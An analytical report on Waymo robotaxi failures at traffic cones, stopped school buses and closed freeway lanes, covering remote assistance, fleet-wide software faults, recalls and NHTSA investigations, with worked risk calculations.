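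**Asking remote assistance** brings in human judgement, but the person sees only what the car's sensors show and can give bad advice. 4brad's *Waymo Peforms Embarrassingly In Construction Cone Situation* describes a Waymo car that got stuck among roadworks cones. After an attempt to help it remotely, it waited a long time, moved, and stalled again between two lanes. Waymo sent a crew to drive it away. Jalopnik's *Watch A Waymo AV Get Freaked Out By Traffic Cones* reports that before the crew arrived, a road worker removed the cone in front of the car, which drove off and then stopped at another cone. Wan and colleagues describe what appears to be the same ride. They note that the cones weren't blocking the road, that the car asked for help twice and that the help made matters worse. The passenger lost more than ten minutes.

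An assistant can't do much about a hostile person in front of the car either. Futurism reports that in January 2026 a man punched the windows of an occupied Waymo car and threatened its three passengers for six minutes. The passengers had called the police and Waymo's customer service, but the car could leave only after a crowd distracted him.

Remote assistance is still the best of the four as a general response. When it fails, the car usually stays stopped or moves a short way and stops again, whereas a failure of any of the ignore rules can send the car into a place where people are working. Remote assistance does need enough assistants. If twelve cars get stuck at once, two assistants are on duty and each case takes two minutes, the last two cars wait ten minutes before anyone looks at them.

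### When ignoring an object is justified

Suppose a car has stopped for a cone, and let *p* be the chance that the cone is meaningful. If the car ignores a meaningful cone, it intrudes into a place that it should have stayed out of, at a cost of *C*ᵢ. If it stays stopped for a meaningless one, it blocks the road for nothing, at a cost of *C*ₛ. The right choice in either case costs nothing. The expected cost of ignoring the cone is then *p* × *C*ᵢ, and the expected cost of staying stopped is (1 − *p*) × *C*ₛ. Ignoring is justified only if

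*p* × *C*ᵢ < (1 − *p*) × *C*ₛ

which rearranges to

*p* < *C*ₛ / (*C*ᵢ + *C*ₛ)

If an intrusion is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, *p* must be below 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. This means the probability that the cone means nothing must be above about 99.9%.

These costs are assumptions. In the earlier example with the displaced cone, the planner could pass at a 5% chance of a closure because entering the closed lane cost 80 and waiting cost 50. That is reasonable if the closed lane is known to be empty. A ratio of 1,000 to 1 suits a lane that may have workers in it. If an ambulance is waiting behind the car and stopping costs 20 instead of 1, the threshold rises to about 2%. Creeping past the cone at walking pace makes an intrusion less harmful. If that cuts the cost of an intrusion from 1,000 to 50, the threshold is again about 2%.

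The car's third choice is to ask a remote assistant. Suppose the delay from asking counts as a loss of 0.3, and the assistant always clears a meaningless cone but wrongly clears a meaningful one 1% of the time. The expected loss from asking is then 0.3 + *p* × 0.01 × 1,000, or 0.3 + 10*p*. The table compares the three choices, using the original losses of 1,000 and 1.

| Chance that the cone is meaningful | Ignore | Stay stopped | Ask | Cheapest choice |
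|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.3 | Ignore |
| 0.05% | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.3 | Ask |
| 5% (one cone, in the earlier example) | 50 | 0.95 | 0.8 | Ask |
| 83% (five cones in a slanting line) | 830 | 0.17 | 8.6 | Stay stopped |

With these figures, the car should ignore the cone only if *p* is below about 0.03%. It should ask an assistant if *p* is between 0.03% and 6.4%, and if *p* is higher, it should stay stopped until it can reroute or the cone is gone. The upper limit depends heavily on how often assistants wrongly clear meaningful cones. If they wrongly cleared 10% of them, the limit would fall to about 0.7%.

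### From pranks to roadworks

A rule can meet the 0.1% threshold in the data that prompted it and fail badly elsewhere. Suppose engineers study 10,000 stops during a wave of protests, each with one cone close in front of the car, and find that the cone was meaningful in only five. Ignoring the cone every time would give a total penalty of 5 × 1,000 = 5,000, compared with 9,995 for stopping every time, so a rule to ignore such cones looks like an improvement.

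At roadworks, the same arrangement might be meaningful 60% of the time, because crews put out cones by hand, sometimes in front of a waiting car. Over another 10,000 stops, the total harm would be 6 million from ignoring the cones and 4,000 from stopping for them. Even a small share of stops at roadworks would reverse the result. If one stop in 100 is at roadworks and the rest are like those in the protest data, the average chance that a cone is meaningful is about 0.65%, more than six times the threshold. Ignoring the cones would do less harm than stopping only if fewer than about one stop in 1,200 were at roadworks.

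Engineers could restrict the rule to scenes that look like pranks, but the car would need strong evidence to distinguish a prank from a real closure. For a lone cone with a 5% chance of marking a closure, the evidence would have to be more than about 50 times as likely in a prank as in a real closure to bring *p* below 0.1%. For five cones in a slanting line, it would have to be about 5,000 times as likely. Detecting a person running up with a cone would not be enough, since road workers and police officers also carry cones into the road. A mask or the lack of a reflective vest would be better evidence, though a prankster can buy a vest.

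### How people could exploit the rule

The calculation so far treats *p* as fixed, but people who place cones to stop cars will respond to what the cars do. If the cars began to ignore a lone cone, most pranksters would presumably give up. Suppose the 9,995 pranks in the example fell to 95 and the five meaningful cones remained. The chance that a cone is meaningful would then be 5%, and the rule would fail its own test by a wide margin. If the engineers then withdrew the rule, the pranks might return.

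Pranksters could also block the car with something it must not ignore. The man in Denver used his own car as well as cones, and the man who trapped the three passengers did so just by standing in the way. A rule to ignore cones might therefore do little to reduce deliberate obstruction, while the risk at real closures would remain.

A predictable rule could also help someone cause a more serious accident. If cars disregard closures that look a certain way, a person who knows this could alter a real closure to match and send cars into it. Misusing a cone can already strand a car and block the traffic behind it, but under such a rule, tampering with cones could put a moving car among road workers. One release can carry the rule to an entire fleet, so a trick that works on one car would probably work on the others. Entrepreneur puts Waymo's fleet at nearly 4,000 cars.

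## Why one software update can give every car the same error

Unlike human drivers, thousands of cars running the same release can start making the same mistake with cones in the same week. Even if a fleet makes no more mistakes on average than human drivers, its mistakes can come all at once, and many may happen before engineers have a correction ready.

### None or all 4,000

The numbers in this example are invented, apart from the fleet size, which is close to Waymo's. Suppose each of 4,000 human drivers has a 1% chance of having a bad habit, such as driving past a lone cone without checking what it marks, and that the drivers pick up their habits independently. The expected number of drivers with the habit is 40. The standard deviation, which measures how far the actual number typically falls from the expected one, is

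√(4,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 6

The number will therefore almost always be between 20 and 60.

Now suppose that 4,000 self-driving cars receive the same software release, which has a 1% chance of containing the same habit. The expected number of cars with the habit is still 40, but the actual number will be either zero or 4,000. The standard deviation is 4,000 × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 400, which is more than sixty times as large.

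Both cases follow from one formula. For *n* drivers who each have a chance *p* of the habit,

standard deviation = √(*np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*))

Here *ρ* is the correlation between any two drivers, which is 0 if their habits are independent and 1 if they all run the same software. Human drivers aren't fully independent, since they learn from the same instructors and copy one another. A correlation of 0.01 would raise their standard deviation from 6 to about 40, still a tenth of the fleet's.

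Harm can grow faster than the number of cars that share an error. One car stopped at a stray cone delays the traffic behind it, but several hundred stopped on the same evening can keep ambulances out of a district. The risk also builds up over repeated releases. If a company sends out 25 releases a year, each with an independent 1% chance of containing such an error, the chance that at least one contains it is about 22%.

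### Events before a fix

Once a faulty release has reached the whole fleet, the expected number of failures before the correction is

*E* = *N* × *e* × *f* × *T*

*N* is the number of cars, *e* the number of relevant encounters per car per day, *f* the share of encounters that go wrong, and *T* the number of days until every car has the correction. With 4,000 cars, half an encounter per car per day, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and 50 days, there would be 4,000 × 0.5 × 0.001 × 50 = 100 failures. These numbers are invented too.

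A human driver with the same failure rate would make the mistake once every 2,000 days, or about five and a half years, and might never notice a pattern. The fleet makes it twice a day, so the company gets evidence early, provided somebody recognises that the incidents have a common cause. That would take five days if it required ten incidents and 25 days if it required 50. Testing before the release could easily miss a fault this rare, since 500 simulated encounters would have a 61% chance of producing no failure.

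A company can reduce *N* by releasing updates in stages, and *e* by keeping cars off certain roads or off all roads at certain hours. *N* rises as the fleet grows. Waymo's first recall, in February 2024, covered about 444 vehicles, according to Fronteras Desk's *Waymo issues recall after 2 vehicles collide with same tow truck* (2024). Its November 2026 recall over officers' hand signals covered 4,488. If the failure rate per encounter stays the same, a fleet ten times as large has ten times as many failures a day.

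### School buses: an old rule and a new prediction

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo cars began stopping for these buses and then driving on while children were still getting on or off. In its recall report to NHTSA (25E084), which covers 3,067 vehicles, Waymo traced the behaviour to one software release.

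Waymo had designed its cars to keep out of the way of what it calls priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. This rule had been in the software for some time without causing the problem. The release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new method, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The old rule then applied, and the car moved off to clear the way.

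A software update can change a rule's effect without changing the rule. As an invented example, suppose a car moves whenever it estimates a more than 50% chance that it is blocking a bus. For a bus that is letting children off, the old prediction method puts that chance at 10%, so the car stays. The new method puts it at 60%, so the car moves. An engineer who compared the rule in the two releases would find no difference. The new method might even be more accurate on average at predicting what other vehicles will do.

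A rule for cones could go wrong in the same way. In the earlier example, the planner multiplied the penalty for crossing a cone line by the probability that the cones marked a closure. If a perception update lowered that probability for tapers with missing cones, cars would start entering closed lanes even though nobody had changed the cone rule.

Waymo's filing gives these dates, all in 2025:

| Date | Event |
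|---|---|
| 20 August | First release with the changed prediction method |
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys the release widely |
| 22 September | First known event: a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then proceeds before the stop arm is in |
| 25 September | First of 12 traffic citations that Waymo links to the fault |
| October | Engineers look into a rise in such events, find the cause and write a correction |
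| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides to send the correction as a hotfix, outside the normal release schedule |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the hotfix on all affected vehicles in steps |
| 14 November | Last of the 12 citations |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall report |

The rollout ended 56 days after the first known event, close to the 50 days in the invented example. The decision to send the hotfix came 38 days after that event, so most of the delay came before the hotfix was ready. Installing it took only 12 days. Over-the-air updates speed up installation, but engineers still have to notice the fault, find its cause and test a correction.

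Waymo found the first event through its own monitoring; neither a police officer nor a bus camera had prompted a citation for it. The company realised only later that this was the first case of the fault. The filing reports no collisions and states that the sensors for detecting pedestrians kept working while the cars passed the buses.

NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October, before the hotfix. Its opening notice, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), cites media reports as the prompt. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that an Atlanta television station had shown video of one car driving round a bus. The agency thought other such incidents had likely occurred, based on its talks with Waymo and the fleet's roughly 2 million miles a week. A video of one careless human driver wouldn't support that inference,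 because other drivers don't share that driver's habits.

The changed prediction can't explain every case, however. Atlanta's schools recorded six Waymo cars passing their buses between May, three months before the release, and 11 November, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). Waymo also first explained the event in the video differently. In ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*, a spokesperson says that the car approached from an angle at which the flashing lights and stop sign weren't visible. That would be a perception problem, which reordering the planner's priorities wouldn't solve.

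The Austin school district in Texas counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school buses* (2025), while Waymo linked the 12 citations in the filing to the fault. Some of the other seven may have had different causes.

### After the remedy

On 5 November 2025, Waymo wrote to the Austin district that software updates were in place to resolve the problem. Quartz's *Waymo has a school bus problem* reports that the district then recorded five more incidents and complained of an average of 1.5 violations a week. The 12-day rollout began on the date of the letter, so some of the cars involved may still have had the old software.

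That doesn't explain the later incidents. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports a twentieth Austin citation as of 1 December, two weeks after the rollout ended. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* puts the district's count at 24 by mid-January.

The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon. This would have cut encounters with school buses to nearly zero while the cause of the remaining incidents was still unclear, but Waymo would have lost about eight hours of service each school day. Waymo refused. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, safety researcher Philip Koopman asks what criteria a company should use to decide whether to suspend operations when it has documented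 proof that its software is breaking road rules. He also points out that Waymo could have put safety drivers in the cars.

NHTSA opened its investigation of the update, recall query RQ26006, on 6 November 2026. It covers 2,895 vehicles and will also look for the causes of the later incidents. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's reason, that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the remedy date. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on the agency's notice, adds that NHTSA found "a large number of reported incidents" but marked the total as confidential. The notice lists eight citations from Austin separately. A recall query can lead to a demand for a new or wider recall, but it isn't a finding that the remedy failed.

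A majority of incidents after the remedy doesn't necessarily mean that the cars got worse, because that period was much longer. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks, and the query opened 50 weeks after the rollout ended. Suppose there were two incidents a week during the nine weeks and one every two weeks after that. Then 25 of the 43 incidents would have come after the remedy, even though the weekly rate had fallen by three-quarters. Those 25 would still need explaining, because Waymo had described the hotfix as a correction of the behaviour, not a reduction.

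Waymo replied, in The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), that it has made significant improvements and has "received no citations since March 2026". That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer, when few school buses run. Citations also miss some events, including the first one in Waymo's own filing. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* (2026) describes an incident on 25 March, near the start of the period without citations.

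### A wrong answer from a person

One of the incidents after the remedy had nothing to do with how the software ranked its rules. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The findings are preliminary, and the board hasn't determined a probable cause.

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars drove past the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car asked remote assistance, "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No", and the Waymo car, followed by the car behind it, drove past the extended stop arms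 without a crash.

The car had stopped correctly, and it probably would have stayed there if it hadn't requested help. In the earlier calculation for cones, requesting help was the best choice over a wide range because the assistant wrongly cleared only 1% of meaningful cones. The Austin case is an example of this kind of error, and it shows why the software may need a limit on what an assistant can overrule. For example, if the car detects flashing red lights with high confidence, the software could require a second person to agree before the car moves.

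An assistant's mistake normally affects one car, much like a human driver's. But the software determines when a car sends an assistant a question and how that question is worded, so a badly worded question would go out from every car in the fleet. The NTSB hasn't said whether the wording, the video or something else led to the wrong answer.

### Failures minutes apart

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup that faced backwards and sat at an angle across a turn lane and a traffic lane. A Waymo car hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither car had passengers and nobody was injured. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) explains that the software predicted the pickup's motion incorrectly because the two trucks faced different directions.

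A vehicle normally moves the way it points, so a prediction based on that would usually be right but would fail for this pickup every time. If two human drivers each had an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of misjudging the pickup, both would do so once in a million such encounters. After one Waymo car hit it, a second collision was likely because the other car would make the same prediction from a similar position. Waymo began installing a correction nine days later. No software update could have prevented the second collision in the few minutes after the first, but warning nearby cars to avoid that road might have.

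A company can respond to a bad release more quickly if it still has a good one to restore. In October 2021, Tesla withdrew version 10.3 of FSD Beta, a driver-assistance system, about a day after releasing it and temporarily restored the previous version, because drivers had reported false collision warnings. Drivers were supervising these cars, so they could report the problem at once and override the software, which nobody in a driverless car can do.

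Rolling back to an earlier release fixes only faults that the new release introduced, and it also removes any improvements. In the school bus case, rolling back would have restored the old prediction method, along with any faults the new method had corrected. It wouldn't have prevented the Atlanta case from May, which happened under an earlier release.

Many cars can also fail together without a new software release if one event puts them all in the same situation. When a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 left traffic signals dark, Waymo cars stalled at them. Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix as New Crash Involving Child Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the stalled cars delayed one emergency vehicle for 40 minutes, that Waymo shut down its service, and that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. Head Topics is a news aggregator, and its account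 of the Austin remote-assistance case differs from the NTSB's, so these details are less certain than those in the federal documents.

Stopping at an unlit traffic light is a cautious response for one car, but when dozens of cars do it within minutes, they block junctions for each other and for other traffic. The queue for remote assistance also grows, and a company that planned for the usual number of requests, spread over the day, would have far too few assistants.

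The same could happen with cones. If a city put out thousands of cones along a marathon route, and the cars stopped at any cone that wasn't on the map, the fleet would stall across the city even if its latest software release had no faults.

### Corrections that spread as fast as errors

The ability to change every car at once is also the strongest argument for fleet-wide updates. When a human driver gets a ticket for passing a school bus, at most that driver learns from it. After the two minor collisions in Phoenix, Waymo changed how its entire fleet predicts the motion of towed vehicles. It finished the rollout on 12 January 2024, 32 days after the collisions, and the correction reached even cars that had never encountered a pickup towed backwards.

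Some corrections reach the fleet even faster. The weather limits after the San Antonio flood reached every affected car the same day. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) attributes this partly to Waymo owning every affected vehicle, which meant it didn't need to notify customers. The Straits Times reports that Waymo also finished its update on officers' hand signals on 6 November 2026, 13 days before it filed the recall.

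Whether a fleet ends up with fewer failures than human drivers depends on how often new faults appear and how quickly engineers remove them. In the invented example, 40 human drivers have the bad habit, and together they make the mistake once every 50 days. If they never improve, that comes to 73 failures in ten years. The fleet gets 250 releases in those ten years at 25 a year, and each has a 1% chance of a fault that causes two failures a day until engineers correct it. With *T* days to correct a fault, the expected total is

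250 × 0.01 × 2 × *T* = 5*T*

If *T* is 50 days, the fleet has 250 failures, more than three times as many as the human drivers. If *T* is ten days, it has 50. The fleet does better than the human drivers only if engineers correct a typical fault within about 15 days or release faulty updates less often. The school bus case, at 56 days, would exceed that limit.

Rushing a correction is risky because the correction is itself a new software release. If engineers cut testing from two weeks to two days and the chance of a new fault rises from 1% to 5%, they may replace one shared error with another. Restrictions such as the weather limits are safer to install quickly because they mostly keep cars out of a situation instead of changing how they drive in it.

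### Crash rates and single rules

Waymo answers criticism of particular incidents by comparing its overall crash rate with that of human drivers. In December 2025, NPR reported that the company claimed 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians in the cities where it operates. Waymo expresses the second figure as "twelve times fewer" in its statements about school buses. It also told CBS News that its cars have a fifth as many injury crashes as human drivers. Head Topics reported that by November 2026, Waymo's figure for crashes with serious injuries had improved to 95% fewer.

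All of these figures come from Waymo, which has an obvious interest in them. NPR reports that independent analyses by the news site Ars Technica and the newsletter *Understanding AI* support the general claim that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. There is no strong reason to doubt that claim, but it is very weak evidence of whether the cars handle cones, or any other rare situation, correctly.

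An average crash rate weights each situation by how often it occurs. Suppose human drivers have 100 serious crashes over a very large distance and the fleet has 5 over the same distance, a reduction of 95%. Suppose also that lane closures make up one mile in 10,000 and are as dangerous as other miles. A new release then makes the fleet's driving at closures 100 times as dangerous. Closures used to contribute 0.0005 of the 5 crashes and now contribute 0.05, so the total rises to about 5.05. The fleet still has 94.95% fewer crashes than human drivers, which would be reported as 95%, but at closures it now crashes five times as often as they do.

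Crash rates also leave out violations that don't cause a crash. None of the 12 citations in the school bus filing involved a collision, so the fault didn't affect Waymo's crash figures while it lasted. Any of those events could have become a serious crash if a child had stepped out at the wrong moment. Similarly, a lack of crashes at closed lanes wouldn't show that cars were recognising the closures.

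The figures also describe past releases. According to NHTSA, Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, but none of those miles tested the prediction method that Waymo released in August. A record of usually safe releases is a reason to expect the next one to be safe, but it is not evidence about the changes in that release.

Comparisons based on a single event have a different weakness. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, California, and she had minor injuries. Waymo said that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her, and that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that NHTSA is examining how the car is meant to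 behave near schools at drop-off times. Waymo's comparison concerns braking after the child appeared, so it doesn't settle whether a careful driver would have been going more slowly past a double-parked car outside a school.

Comparing the cars with human drivers on one rule requires the failures per encounter for both in similar places. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told KSAT that the November updates had raised performance around school buses "to a level better than human drivers". That may be true, since five human drivers passed the bus on East Oltorf Street that morning. He has also said that the cars handle thousands of school bus encounters a week. If that means 3,000, and Austin's 1.5 violations a week had been the only ones in the country, the cars would have failed about once in 2,000 encounters. The real rate was presumably higher, because Austin's buses carry cameras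 that record passing vehicles and other districts may catch fewer cases. According to the recall filing, Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers improperly pass school buses, but the filing gives no rate for them or for the cars.

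## Robotaxis in closed freeway lanes in 2026, before and after the software fix

Between April and November 2026, Waymo's driverless cars entered closed freeway lanes or construction zones at least 24 times. Waymo updated the software of every affected car in June, and 11 of the 24 entries came after the update. The spring figures below come from Waymo's recall report to NHTSA, and the autumn figures come from AutoSpies's account of a later filing.

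| Date in 2026 | Place | Entries | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Phoenix | 6 | Freeway restrictions, then operational changes |
| 18 May | San Francisco Bay Area | 7 | Freeway pause, then the June software update |
| 1 October to 6 November | Not given | 8 | Narrower operating scope on freeways from 6 November |
| 9 November | Not given | 3 | Freeway pause in every market from 11 November |

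Waymo opened freeway rides to the public on 12 November 2025, less than five months before the first of these entries. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, calls driverless freeway driving "easy to conceive, yet hard to truly master" in CBS News' *Waymo robotaxis begin using freeways*.

An earlier incident showed how one car's mistake at a closure can draw in others. The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024) describes a Waymo car that was returning to its depot when it pulled over in a coned-off area at a Highway 101 on-ramp. Its only other route was the freeway, which Waymo then used only with a human driver. Five more Waymo cars and some human drivers followed it into the closure. Waymo cleared the lanes within 30 minutes.

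### Thirteen entries in April and May

In Phoenix, six cars drove past freeway ramp-closure signs and into construction zones that had been on the road agency's schedule. According to Waymo's recall report (26E035), this happened because the cars did not recognise the signs.

If a crew has closed the whole freeway, the devices at the ramp may be the last warning to stay out. Beyond them, the lanes may be empty with no taper across them, much like a freeway late at night. The software therefore has to read the ramp sign in time, but Ghosh and colleagues' text readers did worst on small, distant signs.

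Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing the Phoenix entries on 20 April, nine days after the first and one day after the other five. It restricted freeway driving until Waymo had made operational changes, including better awareness of closures. Waymo doesn't say whether the restrictions applied outside Phoenix or when they ended, but its cars were on Bay Area freeways on 18 May.

That day, seven cars drove between the cones separating their lane from a closed one. Cones may be placed up to 130 feet apart, so the cars could pass through without knocking any over.

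Elliot Slade was riding from San Mateo to San Francisco with his fiancée in May, probably in one of those seven cars. In CBS News' *San Francisco man recalls being inside Waymo*, he says the car struggled where several lanes merged, then "accelerated to highway speeds down this construction lane" for roughly 20 seconds. He put its speed at 70 mph. The speed and duration are a frightened passenger's estimates, though he also filmed part of the ride. At 70 mph, a car covers about 2,050 feet in 20 seconds, more than three times the 645-foot buffer the manual suggests at 65 mph. Police chased the car, which left the freeway and pulled over in a residential area. A Waymo representative spoke to the couple only after it pulled over.

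Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, within a day of the Bay Area entries. Its Safety Board asked for more information on 1 June and decided on a recall on 8 June, three weeks after the entries. In the school bus case, the recall decision came ten weeks after the first known event, and Waymo refused to keep its cars off the road while Austin's school buses were running. A freeway pause was easier to accept because the cars could still carry passengers on city streets.

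The recall covered 3,871 vehicles that had Waymo's fifth-generation driving system and could drive on freeways without a human driver. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* identifies them as the company's Jaguars.

### Two faults that look alike from outside

For the Bay Area entries, Waymo says the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. It doesn't say which fault applied to which car, and it left the form's separate field for the cause blank. For Phoenix, it mentions only the recognition failure.

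If a lorry brakes hard in front of a self-driving car beside a line of cones, the car might enter the closed lane for one of two reasons. The software may have recognised the closure but ranked the lorry as the greater danger and used the closed lane to avoid it, or it may have missed the closure and chosen the lane because it was the emptiest. Slade's description fits either fault, because in both cases a witness would see the car leave a crowded lane and drive off down an empty one.

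Waymo's engineers can distinguish a ranking problem from a recognition problem by checking the software's estimated probability of a closure when the car crossed the cones. A high estimate suggests the problem was in the ranking, while a low estimate suggests it was in recognition.

Correcting the ranking does little if the car has failed to recognise the closure. In the earlier debris example, the penalty for staying in the lane was 60, and the penalty for crossing the cones was 80 multiplied by the probability of a closure. If engineers raise the 80 to 800, the car stays out of a lane with an estimated 83% probability of being closed, because the penalty for crossing is now 664. But if the car detects so little of the closure that it estimates the probability at 5%, the penalty for crossing is only 40, and the car still enters.

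Engineers could raise the penalty above 1,200 to keep the car out even then. But the car would then also wait behind a stray cone assigned the same 5% probability, because the expected penalty for passing it would be more than 60 and the penalty for waiting is 50. A company that relied on the ranking alone would therefore bring back the needless stops.

### The remedy, part by part

The original recall report, dated 17 June, gives almost no detail about the remedy. In it, Waymo promised NHTSA software improvements for avoiding and detecting construction zones, along with "additional operational protocols". Waymo had begun installing the software on 16 June and finished on 29 June. The amended report, dated 2 July, lists the individual changes.

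The first change Waymo lists is better recognition of freeway construction zones. It doesn't disclose how the software achieves this, whether by reading more signs, linking cones over longer distances or some other method, and it gives no before-and-after figures. It also gives no details or figures for the new priorities, which rank construction zones "more appropriately" against other freeway hazards. That wording doesn't commit Waymo to always ranking the zone above every other hazard, the strict order that worked badly in the debris example.

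The updated cars also slow down when they detect that they may be in a construction zone, so they can respond to evidence too weak to justify leaving the freeway. Waymo gives no target speed, but a car that slowed to 25 mph would take about 18 seconds to cross a 645-foot buffer, instead of seven at 65 mph. A collision at 25 mph would involve about 15% of the energy of one at the higher speed. If there is no construction zone, however, the car is driving slowly in a fast lane with traffic coming up behind it.

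Another change improves the response to authorised emergency vehicles, again when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone. A car like Slade's, with police behind it in a closed lane, would need this. The change doesn't help a car that hasn't detected the zone or, as the report words it, one that meets police elsewhere on the freeway.

Waymo also made two operational changes. It improved how it identifies planned construction zones and keeps cars out of them, which suits the Phoenix closures, but a closure that a crew sets up at short notice after a crash wouldn't be on any list of planned zones. Waymo also gave remote assistants more ability to help a car that has already entered a zone, so they could help it find a way out, but only after it had passed the cones.

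Recognition, ranking and advance information help keep a car out of a closed lane. The lower speed, the response to emergency vehicles and remote assistance mostly limit the danger once a car is inside. Waymo thus designed the remedy assuming that some cars would still get in. An entry after the fix does not by itself prove that every part failed, and a slow entry that ended quickly would be evidence that the measures to limit danger had worked.

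### The return to freeways

Waymo installed the software between 16 and 29 June. The amended report says the company "began to resume freeway operations" on 25 June, four days before the last cars had the update. Waymo could have done this safely by sending back only updated cars, but the report doesn't specify which cars returned first.

Press accounts put the return to freeways a month later. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), a repost on a minor site, says it began in Phoenix on 29 July. Lautier's *Waymo retire ses robotaxis de toutes les autoroutes* gives the end of July, and Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* says only July.

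Both dates can be correct if Waymo first sent cars back onto freeways without paying passengers. "Freeway operations" in a safety filing can include empty cars, while reporters would mostly notice when customers could book freeway trips again. No source confirms this sequence, but the best reading is that freeway driving resumed on 25 June and public rides probably resumed on 29 July.

### Eleven entries in the autumn

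Lautier writes that the correction lasted just over three months, until an incident on 5 November. The recall record shows a shorter period. Eight of the 11 autumn entries happened between 1 October and 6 November, so the first of these may have come only nine weeks after passengers returned to the freeways.

On 6 November, Waymo narrowed the conditions under which its cars could use freeways. Three more cars entered closed lanes on 9 November. The press reports on these events don't describe the new limits, so it is unclear whether the three cars were driving within them. If the limits excluded certain roads or hours, a crew could still have closed a lane on a freeway that remained open to Waymo's cars.

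In the best-known of the autumn entries, three cars entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. A spokesperson for California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) dated it to 5 November, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) gives the same date. The recall account has three entries on 9 November and doesn't name the place.

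These may be two separate groups of three cars. If so, the Burlingame entries are among the eight up to 6 November, and Waymo narrowed the operating scope the day after them. If they are the same three cars, one of the dates is wrong and the Burlingame entries came after the new limits. Kelety reports one incident, but according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, the three cars entered "on separate occasions".

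A remark by the DMV doesn't settle the date either. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the department said the November incidents came despite a prior restriction and after corrective actions. If the department meant the limits of 6 November, that would support the later date for Burlingame, but it could also have meant the restrictions that followed the May entries.

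Waymo reports no collisions or injuries from the autumn entries, and its June filing mentions none from the spring. But 24 entries are too few to show that entering a closed lane is safe. If each entry independently carried a 5% chance of a collision, there would still be about a 29% chance of no collisions in 24 entries. Entries into the same closure on the same night aren't independent, though, because a crew working further along lowers the risk for all of them.

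### The police traffic break

On 6 November, California Highway Patrol (CHP) officers were holding back traffic on northbound Interstate 280 in the San Francisco area while debris was cleared. In this manoeuvre, called a traffic break, patrol cars slow or stop all the vehicles behind them to leave an empty stretch of road ahead. A traffic break does not need cones or signs, because the patrol cars serve as the temporary traffic control.

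A driverless Waymo car tried to get past California Highway Patrol (CHP) officers running a traffic break. The CHP confirmed that several officers blocked it with their vehicles and that it then stayed back with the other traffic, according to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*. It was unclear whether anyone was inside the Waymo.

Accounts of the video, which drew more than 3.3 million views, differ on how aggressively the car drove. Potter writes in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* that the car edged towards a gap and hesitated, and a patrol car then closed it. Freedom Bunker says the car sped past stopped traffic, and AutoSpies adds that it briefly used the shoulder. The accounts may describe different moments of the same attempt.

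A planner favors the empty road beyond a traffic break for the same reason it favors an empty lane behind cones, which is that the road allows quick progress and has no obvious obstacle. However, officers may be on foot beyond the break, picking up debris. The June remedy may not have covered this case, because its improved response to emergency vehicles applied when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone, and a traffic break has none.

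The CHP had no contact with Waymo about the incident, so a remote assistant could have learned what the officers were doing only from the car's cameras or from general knowledge of traffic breaks. It is unclear whether Waymo counted this car among the eight entries up to 6 November.

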